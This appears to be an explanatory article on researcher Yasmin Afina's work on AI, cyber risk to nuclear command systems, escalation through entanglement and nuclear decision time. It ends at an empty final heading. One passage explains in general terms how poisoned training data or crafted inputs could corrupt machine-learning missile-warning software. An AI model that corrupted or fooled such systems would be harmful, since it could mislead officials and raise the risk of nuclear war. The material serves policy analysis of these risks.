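# Yasmin Afina on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear escalation

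## Who Yasmin Afina is and what the nuclear debate is about

Yasmin Afina is a researcher in international law and security at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a policy institute in Geneva. Afina's writing on nuclear weapons is about how digital networks, and the artificial intelligence that armed forces now build into them, could bring nuclear-armed states closer to a war that neither side wants.

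A machine that launches missiles on its own is only a small part of that worry. Many computers, cables and people stand between a satellite that detects a launch and a president who decides how to respond, and an error or intrusion at any point could mislead the president. The United States is now rebuilding much of this system. *On the Precipice* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls the work long overdue and notes that scholars and policymakers have given it less attention than the new weapons. After an earlier meeting on the subject, FAS (2025) reported that interest in adding AI to the American system was growing faster than a clear understanding of the risks, and that nobody had properly tested the assumption that AI would make the system more stable.

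*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports a chatbot search for work since 2022 that mentioned both subjects. The search found several hundred items, and the prevailing view in them was negative. But it left out anything the US military had written, so it is a poor guide to what the people who run the systems think.

### Career and works

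Afina trained as a lawyer in Toulouse, Essex and Geneva, and worked for UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs before joining Chatham House, the London policy institute. *Yasmin Afina*, a University of Essex student profile, dates that move to April 2019. Afina started there as a research assistant on nuclear weapons, cyber and AI projects, and later led its AI policy work before returning to UNIDIR.

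Alongside this, Afina pursued a doctorate at Essex. Its subject was what international humanitarian law requires of those who develop AI for military targeting, according to *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. Humanitarian law protects civilians in war and limits how armies may fight. The doctorate helps explain why reliability comes up so often in Afina's work. Commanders can't judge whether an attack would be lawful if it depends on a system whose behavior they can't predict.

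The works that bear on nuclear risk, or on military AI more widely, are these:

- April 2020: Borrie, Rost Rublee and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence in the 21st Century*, ask whether deterrence still works as Cold War theory supposed. Afina was one of three editors.
- July 2020: Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020), in *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, examine how cyberattacks on the alliance's command systems could lead to escalation.
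- August 2020: Afina (2020), in *Rage Against the Algorithm*, cautions armed forces against overestimating what AI can do in battle.
- March 2023: Afina gives oral evidence to a parliamentary committee, with Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The transcript is the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023).
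- September 2024: Afina (2024), in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, summarises what states said about military AI at five regional consultations.
- 2024 and 2025: Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli, a UNIDIR colleague, write a paper on priorities for governing military AI and a briefing note for states.
- July 2025: Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, propose a ten-step road map for national and international policy.
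- February 2026: Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports on a second round of five consultations.

Not everything in the UNIDIR publications can be attributed to Afina. The copy of the road map sent to the United Nations names six authors. UNIDIR's recommended citation for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) credits only the institute's Security and Technology Programme, so nothing in that publication can safely count as Afina's own view. Both consultation reports name Afina as the drafter, but they mostly record what participants thought. The 2026 report records participants' worries about escalation between nuclear-armed states, which are evidence of what governments and experts fear but only weak evidence of what Afina believes.

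### The April 2020 essays

The same caution applies to the deterrence essays, which Afina edited with Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis. Eight specialists wrote the essays in pairs on four themes, and the arguments are theirs.

John Borrie's chapter challenges the underlying assumption that leaders rank their preferences rationally and grow more careful as nuclear war comes nearer. Borrie cites psychological research showing that people judge probability badly and tend to treat unlikely events as impossible. Maria Rost Rublee adds a political difficulty. A state that misreads its rival's priorities may underestimate how ready that rival is to escalate. Cristina Varriale's chapter covers the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons as it applies to Korea, and Tanya Ogilvie-White's covers the same promise to Australia.

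Andrew Futter's chapter comes closest to the subject of AI. Futter argues that new technology is changing both the threats a state must deter and the tools it has for deterring them. Disabling an enemy's command post used to take bombs, but a network intrusion might now do it, and the victim might discover it only in the middle of a crisis. Better sensors and faster data processing could also expose missiles and submarines that used to be safe because nobody could find them. Futter thinks this may make striking first common policy again, possibly with non-nuclear means. Jamie Shea, writing on hostile acts short of open attack, is more hopeful and emphasizes resilient infrastructure and earlier agreement on norms for new technologies.

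The last pair, Peter Watkins and Christine Parthemore, discuss the blurring distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. Parthemore sees significant security value in making that distinction clear again.

Afina is credited only on the editors' introduction and one-page conclusion. In the conclusion, the editors note that the contributors disagree about whether deterrence is worth its risks, and they do not settle the question. They advise governments to plan on the assumption that deterrence may fail in a crisis, and to prepare measures to keep a conflict from growing if it does. They also argue that emerging technologies make it harder to predict how an adversary will perceive events and react to them. This last point was the joint judgement of the three editors in 2020, and Afina and co-authors develop it in later work.

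### The terms of the debate

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. Submarines are the usual example, because neither side gains from a surprise attack if it knows the other's submarines would survive and fire back. If AI helped one side to track those submarines, the other might fear losing them and feel pressure to use its weapons early. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, the nuclear policy analyst Manpreet Sethi lists this threat to "second-strike survivability" first among four routes to instability. Parthemore points out that countries understand strategic stability differently, so one government may see a step as stabilising when it alarms another.

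The debate centres on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures used to warn, command and restrain nuclear forces. Before any order is given, satellites and radars watch for launches, staff assess the sensor data and prepare options, and leaders confer. Secure links then carry the decision to the forces. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* adds two more functions, ending an operation once it has begun and guarding against accidental use. These duties can conflict. A submarine crew must be able to receive a genuine order even in the worst conditions, but must never act on a false one. A change that helps orders get through may therefore also let mistakes through more easily.

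This literature discusses two kinds of unwanted war, and writers often confuse them. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody chose to do. For example, a faulty sensor reports missiles that do not exist, and the state apparently under attack fires back. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the other side reads as a graver threat than was meant. Parthemore's chapter gives the example of American missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States fired one with a conventional warhead, intending a limited strike, the target state might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Parthemore pairs this example with a 2018 statement by Vladimir Putin that Russia would retaliate once convinced that an attack was on its way, a judgement Putin expected to take seconds.

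The distinction matters because accidents and inadvertent wars call for different remedies. Better engineering, backup sensors and independent checks can reduce accidents. They do much less to prevent an inadvertent war, in which all the equipment may work perfectly but one government is mistaken about another's intentions. Clearer signals and separating conventional from nuclear systems are more useful for that. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Afina and colleagues use "inadvertent escalation" when discussing an incident that began with a hardware fault, which would be an accident under the stricter definition. Ovink's phrase to the Lords, "unintended escalation", covers both.

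A decision-support system is software that gathers, filters or interprets information and may recommend action, while a person decides. SIPRI reports that the international discussion, long concerned with autonomous weapons, has widened since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and that reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision support in 2025. Two years earlier, Afina had urged the Lords committee to widen its view in the same way, citing a US National Security Agency programme. The programme searched mobile phone data for patterns of movement that might identify an al-Qaeda courier, and it picked out an Al Jazeera journalist. Afina called it "lethality-enabling", though it was not a weapon, because someone could have chosen a target based on its output.

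In nuclear command, the equivalent would be software that merges satellite and radar data and estimates for an officer how likely it is that an attack has begun. It fires no weapons, so it is not clear that any law or treaty on autonomous weapons would cover it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that agreements to keep humans in charge of launch decisions overshadow the less understood problem that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on.

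Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one way that could happen. An officer who has watched a warning program give correct answers for years may stop looking at the raw radar returns, and so pass on its first serious error as fact. Boulanin, not Afina, named this problem at the Lords hearing as a reason why human supervision might not be enough.

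### How much of the record is about nuclear weapons

Only two of the works listed above concern nuclear weapons directly, both from 2020. Afina edited one with two colleagues and wrote the other, which is mainly about cyberattacks and covers AI only marginally, with two co-authors. European Sources Online's *Archive* lists another title under Afina's name, on NATO and the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its subject is treaty diplomacy. The August 2020 comment, which Afina wrote alone, does not mention nuclear weapons.

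In a House of Lords evidence session of nearly an hour and a half, Afina briefly mentioned nuclear issues three times. She referred to the value of speed for urgent decisions "in the nuclear realm", the difficulty of negotiating the nuclear test-ban treaty, and a leak in which military staff had used a flashcard app to memorise details of US nuclear weapons in Europe without realising that their cards were public. Only the first is relevant to how a crisis might unfold.

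At UNIDIR the emphasis has stayed on military AI in general. The institute's current biography, *Yasmin Afina*, lists nuclear weapons policy under past research experience and interests. Nuclear questions have recently begun to return through the consultations. The 2024 report has no heading on nuclear weapons, and its list of abbreviations omits NC3. The 2026 report has a section on the "AI–NC3 nexus", but it takes up less than one page of about 70.

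Most of Afina's arguments about AI concern aircraft, targeting software and the law of the battlefield, so applying them to nuclear command takes an extra step. The warning that a system may perform worse in the field than in testing applies more strongly to nuclear early warning, because nobody can test the software against a real nuclear attack. The legal arguments about telling civilians from combatants are less useful to a leader with a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine.

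## Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and how they could cause escalation

Afina's most direct work on nuclear risk is the July 2020 paper on NATO's command systems, written with Inverarity and Unal. NATO relies on American and British nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States kept an estimated 150 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and its nuclear command network had as many as 160 systems. Afina and colleagues wanted to inform the public about cyber risks to this network, and to persuade allies without nuclear weapons that protecting it was also their job. For instance, a host country's servers may be less secure than the American equipment that depends on them.

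The authors worked mainly from open sources. Most of these date from the Cold War, and officials have not verified all of them. Private conversations with experts and officials filled some gaps, though the authors warn that these people may censor themselves. The paper can therefore show where nuclear command systems tend to be weak, but not whether NATO's have those weaknesses today. The authors note that some experts doubt the threat because an attacker would need to understand a secret and very complex network, get past its back-ups, and revise the attack whenever the defenders changed something.

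They group the risks under five themes, which they drew from NATO documents themselves and which are not NATO policy:

- Software and networks: the programs and links that carry orders and reports. If they fail, commanders may lose contact with their weapons.
- Data integrity: keeping information from theft and from tampering. A US indictment in 2018 accused a hacking group in China of stealing the personal details of more than 100,000 Navy personnel.
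- Hardware: sensors, cables and computers. In 2016 an unarmed British Trident missile went off course in a test, apparently because of faulty flight data. Nobody had tampered with it, but the authors think tampering with sensors could have similar effects.
- Access controls: limits on who can enter a building or a network. Pentagon inspectors reported in 2018 that missile-defence staff had never fixed a weakness first found in 1990.
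- Security by design: building protection in from the start and training staff to use it. American auditors found in 2018 that the Pentagon had only begun to work out how to do this for weapons.

Most of these examples come from conventional forces, contractors or missile defence, so they are indirect evidence about nuclear command. The paper includes one example from the nuclear force itself.

### The Minuteman incident of October 2010

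Early on 23 October 2010, the US Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles in underground silos. At Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, screens in the launch control centres displayed "Launch Facility Down". According to press reports that Afina and colleagues cite, heat and routine vibration had loosened a circuit card.

Crews could see from the message that they had lost contact, but not why. A loose card and a network intrusion could look much the same at first. In peacetime, people naturally assume that some equipment has broken, and engineers have time to look for the fault. If the same card had come loose while American and Russian forces were fighting, officers would have had to consider that an enemy was disabling the missiles to prevent retaliation. Leaders might then have readied the rest of the force, and Moscow would have seen the preparations without knowing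 about the circuit card. The authors conclude that states need clear procedures for quickly identifying the type of fault.

A single fault like this would probably not be enough to start a war, because losing contact with one's own missiles is not evidence that enemy missiles are on their way. Unal and Lewis (2018) explain in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, an earlier Chatham House study, that at least two independent sources, such as satellites and radar, must confirm a warning that might call for a nuclear response. A loose card in a missile field would not show up on either. But if an intruder had compromised the links between the sensors and the decision-makers, leaders might act on too little information or stop trusting this check. The check would also be less reliable in a war in which the enemy was already attacking the sensors.

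### Entanglement and Acton's mechanisms

An enemy might attack those sensors without any thought of nuclear war, because armed forces use the same satellites, radars or networks for both conventional and nuclear operations. This overlap is called entanglement, and it means that an attack on one kind of operation also affects the other. Afina and co-authors take their account of entanglement from James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) describes two new ways entanglement could cause a nuclear war.

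Acton calls the first "misinterpreted warning". Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. American early-warning satellites are meant to detect a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional Russian missiles and alert the defences that shoot them down. If those defences are working well, Russia has a reason to attack the satellites. Russian commanders would see this as part of the conventional war, but Washington, having lost some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, may think Russia is preparing to launch one. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) uses this example, and Acton gives a shorter version in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

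Cyber operations add to the risk of escalation. Acton warns that a state that finds an intruder inside its warning network could mistake espionage for the start of a destructive attack.

Afina and colleagues describe the second mechanism as "use it or lose it" pressure, a phrase that blurs the fear of losing one's own weapons with the fear of losing the chance to destroy the enemy's. Acton's own term, the "damage-limitation window", refers to the latter. The United States openly plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be fired, and it needs working satellites and communications to do so. If American leaders thought they were about to lose those systems, they might feel they had to strike soon or give up the option.

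A more familiar fear is that a state will lose its own nuclear weapons, which Acton (2019) treats separately, as crisis instability, in *For Better or for Worse*. He gives China as an example. If China adopted a policy of launching its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, American strikes on its warning systems could make Beijing fear that it would lose its missiles unless it fired them.

Acton added a preface explaining that US operations to disarm Russia or China would almost certainly fail, after some readers took Acton to mean that they could succeed. Such operations could still cause escalation if leaders did not fully understand how likely they were to fail and were reluctant to give them up.

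Acton thought the danger was growing, for four reasons. Conventional and cyber weapons were getting better at reaching command systems, and more of those systems had both conventional and nuclear uses. The United States had cut back-ups after the Cold War to save money, and the American, Russian and Chinese militaries all had plans for conventional war that included attacks on command systems. The evidence is best for the United States, and Acton found too little public information to judge how Russian and Chinese back-ups had changed.

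### Is escalation a choice?

Afina and colleagues accept that entanglement is dangerous, but they argue that Acton's scenarios start with states in a posture that favours escalation, which real governments might avoid. The scenarios also treat conventional and cyber forces mainly as a route to escalation, though these forces might help to calm a crisis. Afina and colleagues add that a state may survive the loss of its nuclear forces. "Escalation is a choice", they write, and they object that the mechanisms leave out the people who could decide against it.

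This argument works better against the claim that escalation is inevitable than against Acton, who describes pressures that could lead to it. Acton's remedies also depend on human choice. They include teaching defence officials about entanglement so that they show restraint in a crisis, and making one senior official responsible for managing the risk.

The objection does little to address the risk of a misinterpreted warning. A president who orders a strike after misreading the loss of a satellite has made a choice, but based it on a false belief. Three Russian specialists, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, argue in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts underestimate this danger because they assume that escalation would be deliberate. Afina and her co-authors do not make that mistake, since their discussion of the Minuteman incident depends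 on somebody misreading a fault, but the phrase "escalation is a choice" could lead others to make it.

The objection is stronger against the damage-limitation window, where leaders may fully understand what the enemy has done. If advisers have convinced them in peacetime that a disarming strike would fail, they have good reason not to launch one.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* gives the sceptics some support. It points out that states have struck systems with both conventional and nuclear roles without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that this entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders may decide that hitting such a target is too risky. These are good reasons not to treat escalation as automatic. But past strikes on weapons that can carry either kind of warhead are weak evidence about what would happen if a state blinded the satellites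 that a nuclear power relies on for warning.

### False confidence and false stress

How leaders react to an attack on their command systems depends partly on how much they trusted those systems beforehand. Afina and colleagues suspect that officials sometimes understate the cyber risk and that critics outside government may exaggerate it. They write, "False confidence and false stress are equally problematic". False confidence could lead to accidental nuclear use, while false stress could distort policy and cause overspending.

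The two are not equal in those examples, since wasting money does much less harm than a nuclear explosion. The paper's discussion of deterrence gives a better reason to worry about false stress. A state can risk waiting in a crisis if it is confident it could still retaliate after an attack. Suppose its officers find traces of an intruder in a network that carries launch orders. Every weapon still works, but leaders are no longer sure their orders would get through, so waiting looks more dangerous. If the rival learns of their doubts, it may also fear retaliation less, which would weaken deterrence even though no attack has succeeded.

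A state that suspects an intrusion may be unable to rule it out. Unal and Lewis note that a state might not discover an intrusion for years, or ever, so a search that finds nothing is only partly reassuring. They cite reports that the United States had got into parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. A government in that position has to wonder whether sabotage caused each failed test, even when the cause was bad engineering.

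Unal and Lewis argue that if one side has secretly disabled the other's weapons, both may be overconfident and take greater risks. So a state may behave dangerously either because it has missed a breach or because it wrongly suspects one. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and the argument rests on reasoning about how leaders would behave.

### Where AI enters

The paper's discussion of AI is short and mostly concerns data. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of being given explicit rules. A program for recognising missile launches, for instance, might learn from a large collection of heat readings, each labelled as a launch or as something else. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the collection so that the program learns the wrong pattern. Afina and colleagues warn that the errors would then carry through to the results commanders use.

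Poisoning differs from an ordinary intrusion because the software may misread the data even when every sensor is accurate. It may also be hard to detect. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, points out that nobody can fully trace how the most advanced models get from input to output. Officers who suspected poisoning might therefore be unable to confirm it or rule it out, and they would face the same doubts as those who find traces of an intruder. The danger to nuclear systems is still theoretical, and the 2020 paper supports it with machine-learning research rather than any known attack.

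An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Pavel Karasev, a researcher at Moscow State University who reviewed the paper for the Russian International Affairs Council, adds that specially prepared inputs can cause errors in a system that is already trained and working. He doubts that current cybersecurity can stop this. A state could therefore guard its training data perfectly and still be exposed whenever its software reads a signal that an enemy can influence.

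AI also affects cyber defence. When someone attacks a shared command system, the victim wants to know who did it, what they intended and how soon the system will recover. Afina and co-authors think that increasingly autonomous technology makes the attacker's intent and the recovery time harder to judge. Such technology was already helping to defend networks in 2020, and they expected it might later help attack them. If software chose some of the steps in an intrusion, the damage would be a poor guide to what the government behind it wanted. But they also expected automated tools to become more important in finding and repairing weaknesses.

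### What is known about AI in nuclear command

In 2020 Afina and colleagues wrote that AI had no part in nuclear launch decisions, although armed forces were slowly adopting it elsewhere. Saltini describes how nuclear forces had used an older form of AI for other tasks since the Cold War. These rule-based programs, which follow instructions written by people, helped with missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Early-warning systems were also partly automated.

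The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the fullest public account from that year, summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some from government. They agreed that AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The United States used rule-based software to combine warning data from several command centres and was probably exploring machine learning. The participants did not know whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

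The participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance, and they also considered the existing rule-based software in early warning low-stakes. They worried more about planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers. Their confidence about early warning is reasonable for rule-based software but would not be for machine learning, because a corrupted warning would affect every later step. They themselves thought AI was riskiest where the stakes were high and there was little real data to check it against, and a nuclear attack is an extreme case of this.

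Development has continued since. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The Air Force is also looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, now scattered across some 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (August 2026).

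AI could make an incident like the one in 2010 less dangerous. Agahi suggests that it could spot unusual sensor readings and alert operators that a warning comes from broken equipment. But the benefit depends on protecting the new software. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) warns that the digital upgrade of American satellites will add capabilities but also give attackers more ways in.

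None of this shows AI taking part in a launch decision, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep that decision in human hands. But the public record is mostly American, and even American official documents are scarce. The secrecy is itself a risk. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that states would assume the worst and wrongly believe that a rival had connected its warning system to an automatic launch.

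### Law, recommendations and a Russian critique

In their 2020 paper, Afina and colleagues also consider whether attacks on shared command systems would be lawful. In war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Satellite navigation guides weapons, but civilian infrastructure also depends on it. An attack on such a system might still be lawful if it brought a definite military advantage, but they think it almost impossible to keep the effects of a cyberattack on it within legal limits. It may also be unclear whether a minor intrusion counts as an attack, or whether there is an armed conflict for the law to apply to. These rules do not address escalation, so disabling a purely military warning satellite might be lawful and still start a nuclear war.

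The authors mostly recommend steps that NATO can take by itself. They want governments to publish more about cyber risks where security allows, and independent experts to challenge false certainties. Leaders should examine intelligence critically, although the authors think modelling might help when time is short. States should also design systems that are easy to use safely, because rules such as a ban on smart watches are not enough. NATO should study how its adversaries think about command and control, and reduce its members' reliance on Soviet-era and Russian equipment. It should prioritise its most critical systems because it can't defend everything equally well.

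Karasev praises the research but argues that the lack of any proposed joint measures with rival nuclear powers practically cancels its recommendations. Karasev even considers it dangerous for one side to fix its weaknesses alone, because a state with well-protected command systems might be tempted to disable its rival's by cyberattack and then strike first. Karasev adds that no international body establishes who was behind a cyber incident, so governments assign blame for political reasons.

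Karasev is right that the paper advises NATO to study its adversaries but does not recommend talking to them. Unal had gone further in 2018, recommending with Lewis that governments set up hotlines between them for cyber incidents. But Karasev overstates the consequence of the omission. If NATO's warning systems are less likely to produce a false alarm, Russia is safer too, even without an agreement. The argument about first strikes also depends on a cyberattack reliably preventing retaliation, which would be very hard to achieve. In the review, Karasev mentions NATO's growing cyber forces but does not discuss Russia's.

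Acton, who had already taken a position between the two, thought states should begin with measures they could take alone, because relations were so bad that even starting serious talks would be a breakthrough. If relations improved, states might agree not to interfere with each other's command systems by cyber means, or not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, since the most important warning and communications satellites orbit very high. Acton expected both agreements to be very hard to define and put into practice.

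## Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time for nuclear decisions

On 30 March 2023, the House of Lords committee asked about the greatest benefits and most pressing dangers of autonomous weapons. Charles Ovink of the UN said AI could help leaders by analysing data in real time, but might also leave them fewer minutes to assess a warning and choose a response. Ovink said this could cause tension and misunderstanding, including between nuclear-armed states. Afina then called speed the main advantage of military AI, "especially in the nuclear realm".

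Afina said the advantage held only if the software worked as intended, and that it came with all the risks Ovink had described. But Ovink, not Afina, explicitly warned about decision time, and Afina did not explain how speed would help in a nuclear crisis.

Speed was the last of four benefits on Afina's list. The others were a fuller picture of the battlefield, better intelligence collection, and more realistic simulations for training and wargames. Afina also listed four risks:

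- Hype: people make misleading assumptions about what AI can do, partly because the word "intelligence" suggests a human trait.
- Distorted judgement of risk: competition pushes developers to release products too early. Afina named Google and Microsoft.
- Integration: armed forces have to join new software to existing command, control and communications systems, and the users may not understand it.
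- Technical faults: these include biased algorithms, poor data and results that nobody can explain.

Later in the hearing, Afina said that some situations demand such speed that human cognitive limits may be more of a liability than a safeguard for obeying the law. Afina was answering a question about human control of autonomous weapons and gave no nuclear example. The point applies to a warship under attack from several missiles at once, but it applies poorly to a nuclear launch decision, where a slower response leaves more time to discover a false alarm.

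### The 2020 case against overestimating AI

Afina's condition that the software must work as intended reflects a concern she had already raised in 2020. In August that year, an algorithm beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose deputy director said such tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Afina replied that the result did not make the technology ready for battle. The algorithm had complete information about its surroundings and had practised repeatedly under the same rules. A real pilot must cope with bad weather, poor visibility and an unpredictable enemy.

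Afina's other example was a Google Health program meant to save time in screening eye scans for damage caused by diabetes. It was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory, where it had learned from high-quality images. In clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the scans as too poor to read. Screening took as long as before, if not longer, because people had to deal with the cases the program could not handle.

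Both examples are now historical. Afina's claim that developers would have to program every eventuality is out of date, because current systems cope with many situations that nobody programmed. The objection about test conditions still holds. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that developers would have to use simulated attacks to train nuclear warning software as well as to test it.

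Opacity also remains a problem, because the reasons today's language models give for an answer may not be what produced it. The hardware objection holds in part, because an enemy can still attack a warning centre's sensors, although Afina's point about acceleration damaging an aircraft's sensors does not apply there.

### An illustration with a 30-minute missile flight

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The other timings in this example are invented. Suppose officers need 8 minutes to detect and assess a launch, and another 4 to reach and brief the leaders. If an order to fire back must go out 6 minutes before impact for the missiles to leave their silos in time, the leaders have 12 minutes to decide.

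| Illustrative case | Flight time | Assessment | Briefing | Order must go out before impact by | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 30 min | 8 min | 4 min | 6 min | 12 min |
| Faster analysis | 30 min | 3 min | 4 min | 6 min | 17 min |
| Faster analysis, closer missile | 15 min | 3 min | 4 min | 6 min | 2 min |
| Faster analysis, fear of a faster rival | 30 min | 3 min | 4 min | 18 min | 5 min |

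Faster analysis gives the leaders 5 more minutes. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, they lose far more than 5 minutes, but without the new software they would have had no time at all. In the last case, the weapons are no faster than before, but the leaders fear that their rival's software will help the rival cut their communications early in an attack. They therefore require any order to go out at least 18 minutes before impact, which leaves them less time than they had with the old software.

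Better analysis can save at most the 8 minutes that assessment used to take, while faster weapons, or the fear of them, could eliminate the whole half-hour.

AI's effect on decision time matters most to a state that plans to fire before the enemy's missiles land, a posture called launch on warning. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer give Russia and the United States as examples. France has no such policy or capability. China and India typically keep their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to launch, and a mistaken warning is less likely to start a war. The time available for a decision therefore depends on policy as well as technology.

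### Faster wars and earlier warnings

Chernavskikh and Palayer focus mainly on AI outside the nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional war, nuclear decision-makers may have to react faster even when their own warning system uses no AI. The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces adds to the danger.

Armed forces find a target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, attack and assess the damage. Sethi describes how software that speeds up these steps could let a conflict escalate several levels before diplomats can respond. Sethi contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

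Leaders may also fear that they will lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision, or die in its first strikes before they can make one. Horowitz thinks this fear could push states towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to launch. People also rely more on snap judgement when they are in a hurry.

AI could instead give leaders more time by improving early warning. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a Chatham House article, Messmer (2025) argues that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more of the data. If it detects an attack sooner, leaders have longer to decide and to calm the crisis. But Messmer also warns of false alarms and of the difference between the peacetime data that software learns from and the data it would receive in a crisis.

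Messmer's example of a false alarm is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the alarm. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack. He thought a real American attack would involve more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and little tested.

Faster software would have helped Petrov only if it had also been better at telling sunlight from a missile. Otherwise it would have raised the same false alarm sooner. Petrov doubted the alarm because it didn't fit his sense of how a nuclear war would begin, which didn't come from the sensor data. Extra minutes are most useful to people who can independently check what the machine reports.

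Messmer and the SIPRI authors can both be right, because AI could give leaders earlier warning of a nuclear attack and also speed up the conventional war that comes before it. They disagree about which effect would be larger, and nobody has measured either. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* refers to a growing body of research strongly suggesting that "unconstrained" use of AI in nuclear operations will raise the risk of war. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence that could settle the matter. Horowitz's account is fairer to the evidence, but the two views are closer than they first appear, because the Association's paper refers only to "unconstrained" use, which few people defend.

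### How the risk may change with experience

Horowitz thinks both sides may be right at different times. People often trust a new technology too much at first. Automation bias is strongest in this period, and leaders may take risks in a crisis because they think their surveillance is better than it is. After some accidents, people may trust the technology too little, even though it has improved, and armed forces may reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. With enough experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance.

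Experimental evidence supports the first stage. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse than those without one, missing events that the aid failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it.

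It is harder to see how early warning would reach the last stage of Horowitz's three-stage model. Officers can learn from test launches, space rockets and false alarms how often a program mistakes something harmless for an attack, but they have no similar way to learn how often it would miss or misread a real one. Their trust may therefore rest on how well it avoids false alarms, which is the easier part of the problem. Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that accidents may set adoption back.

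Horowitz puts more weight on whether a state believes its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A state that is confident of this has little reason to give up reliability for speed, but a vulnerable one, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. Horowitz thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern, because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. If this is right, the states most likely to build systems that shorten decision time are those with the most to fear from a rushed decision.

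### How AI could cause misperception

More time does not help much if leaders spend it studying misleading information. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish software that describes a situation from software that predicts events or recommends action. Even software that only describes a situation can push a leader towards escalation through its layout or wording. Predictions that depend on physics, such as where a missile will land, are reliable, but predictions of what a rival government intends are much less so, and that is often what leaders most need to know.

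Sethi writes that errors could also come from a fake video of a leader making a nuclear threat, or from the belief that a rival has pulled ahead in AI. That belief could lead a state to prepare to strike first even if the rival's systems do not work. Sethi quotes a warning in a 2018 RAND report that AI may be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker, and Sethi thinks AI does not remove the doubt about whether a disarming strike would work. Horowitz argues that a strike on mobile missiles could fail because the attacker would need to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. But a government that fears for its missiles may not find this reassuring during a crisis.

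The war in Ukraine is a limited test of whether AI-enabled attacks lead to nuclear escalation. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the air attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to mistake these attacks for the start of a nuclear strike, as it might if the United States carried them out.

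### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

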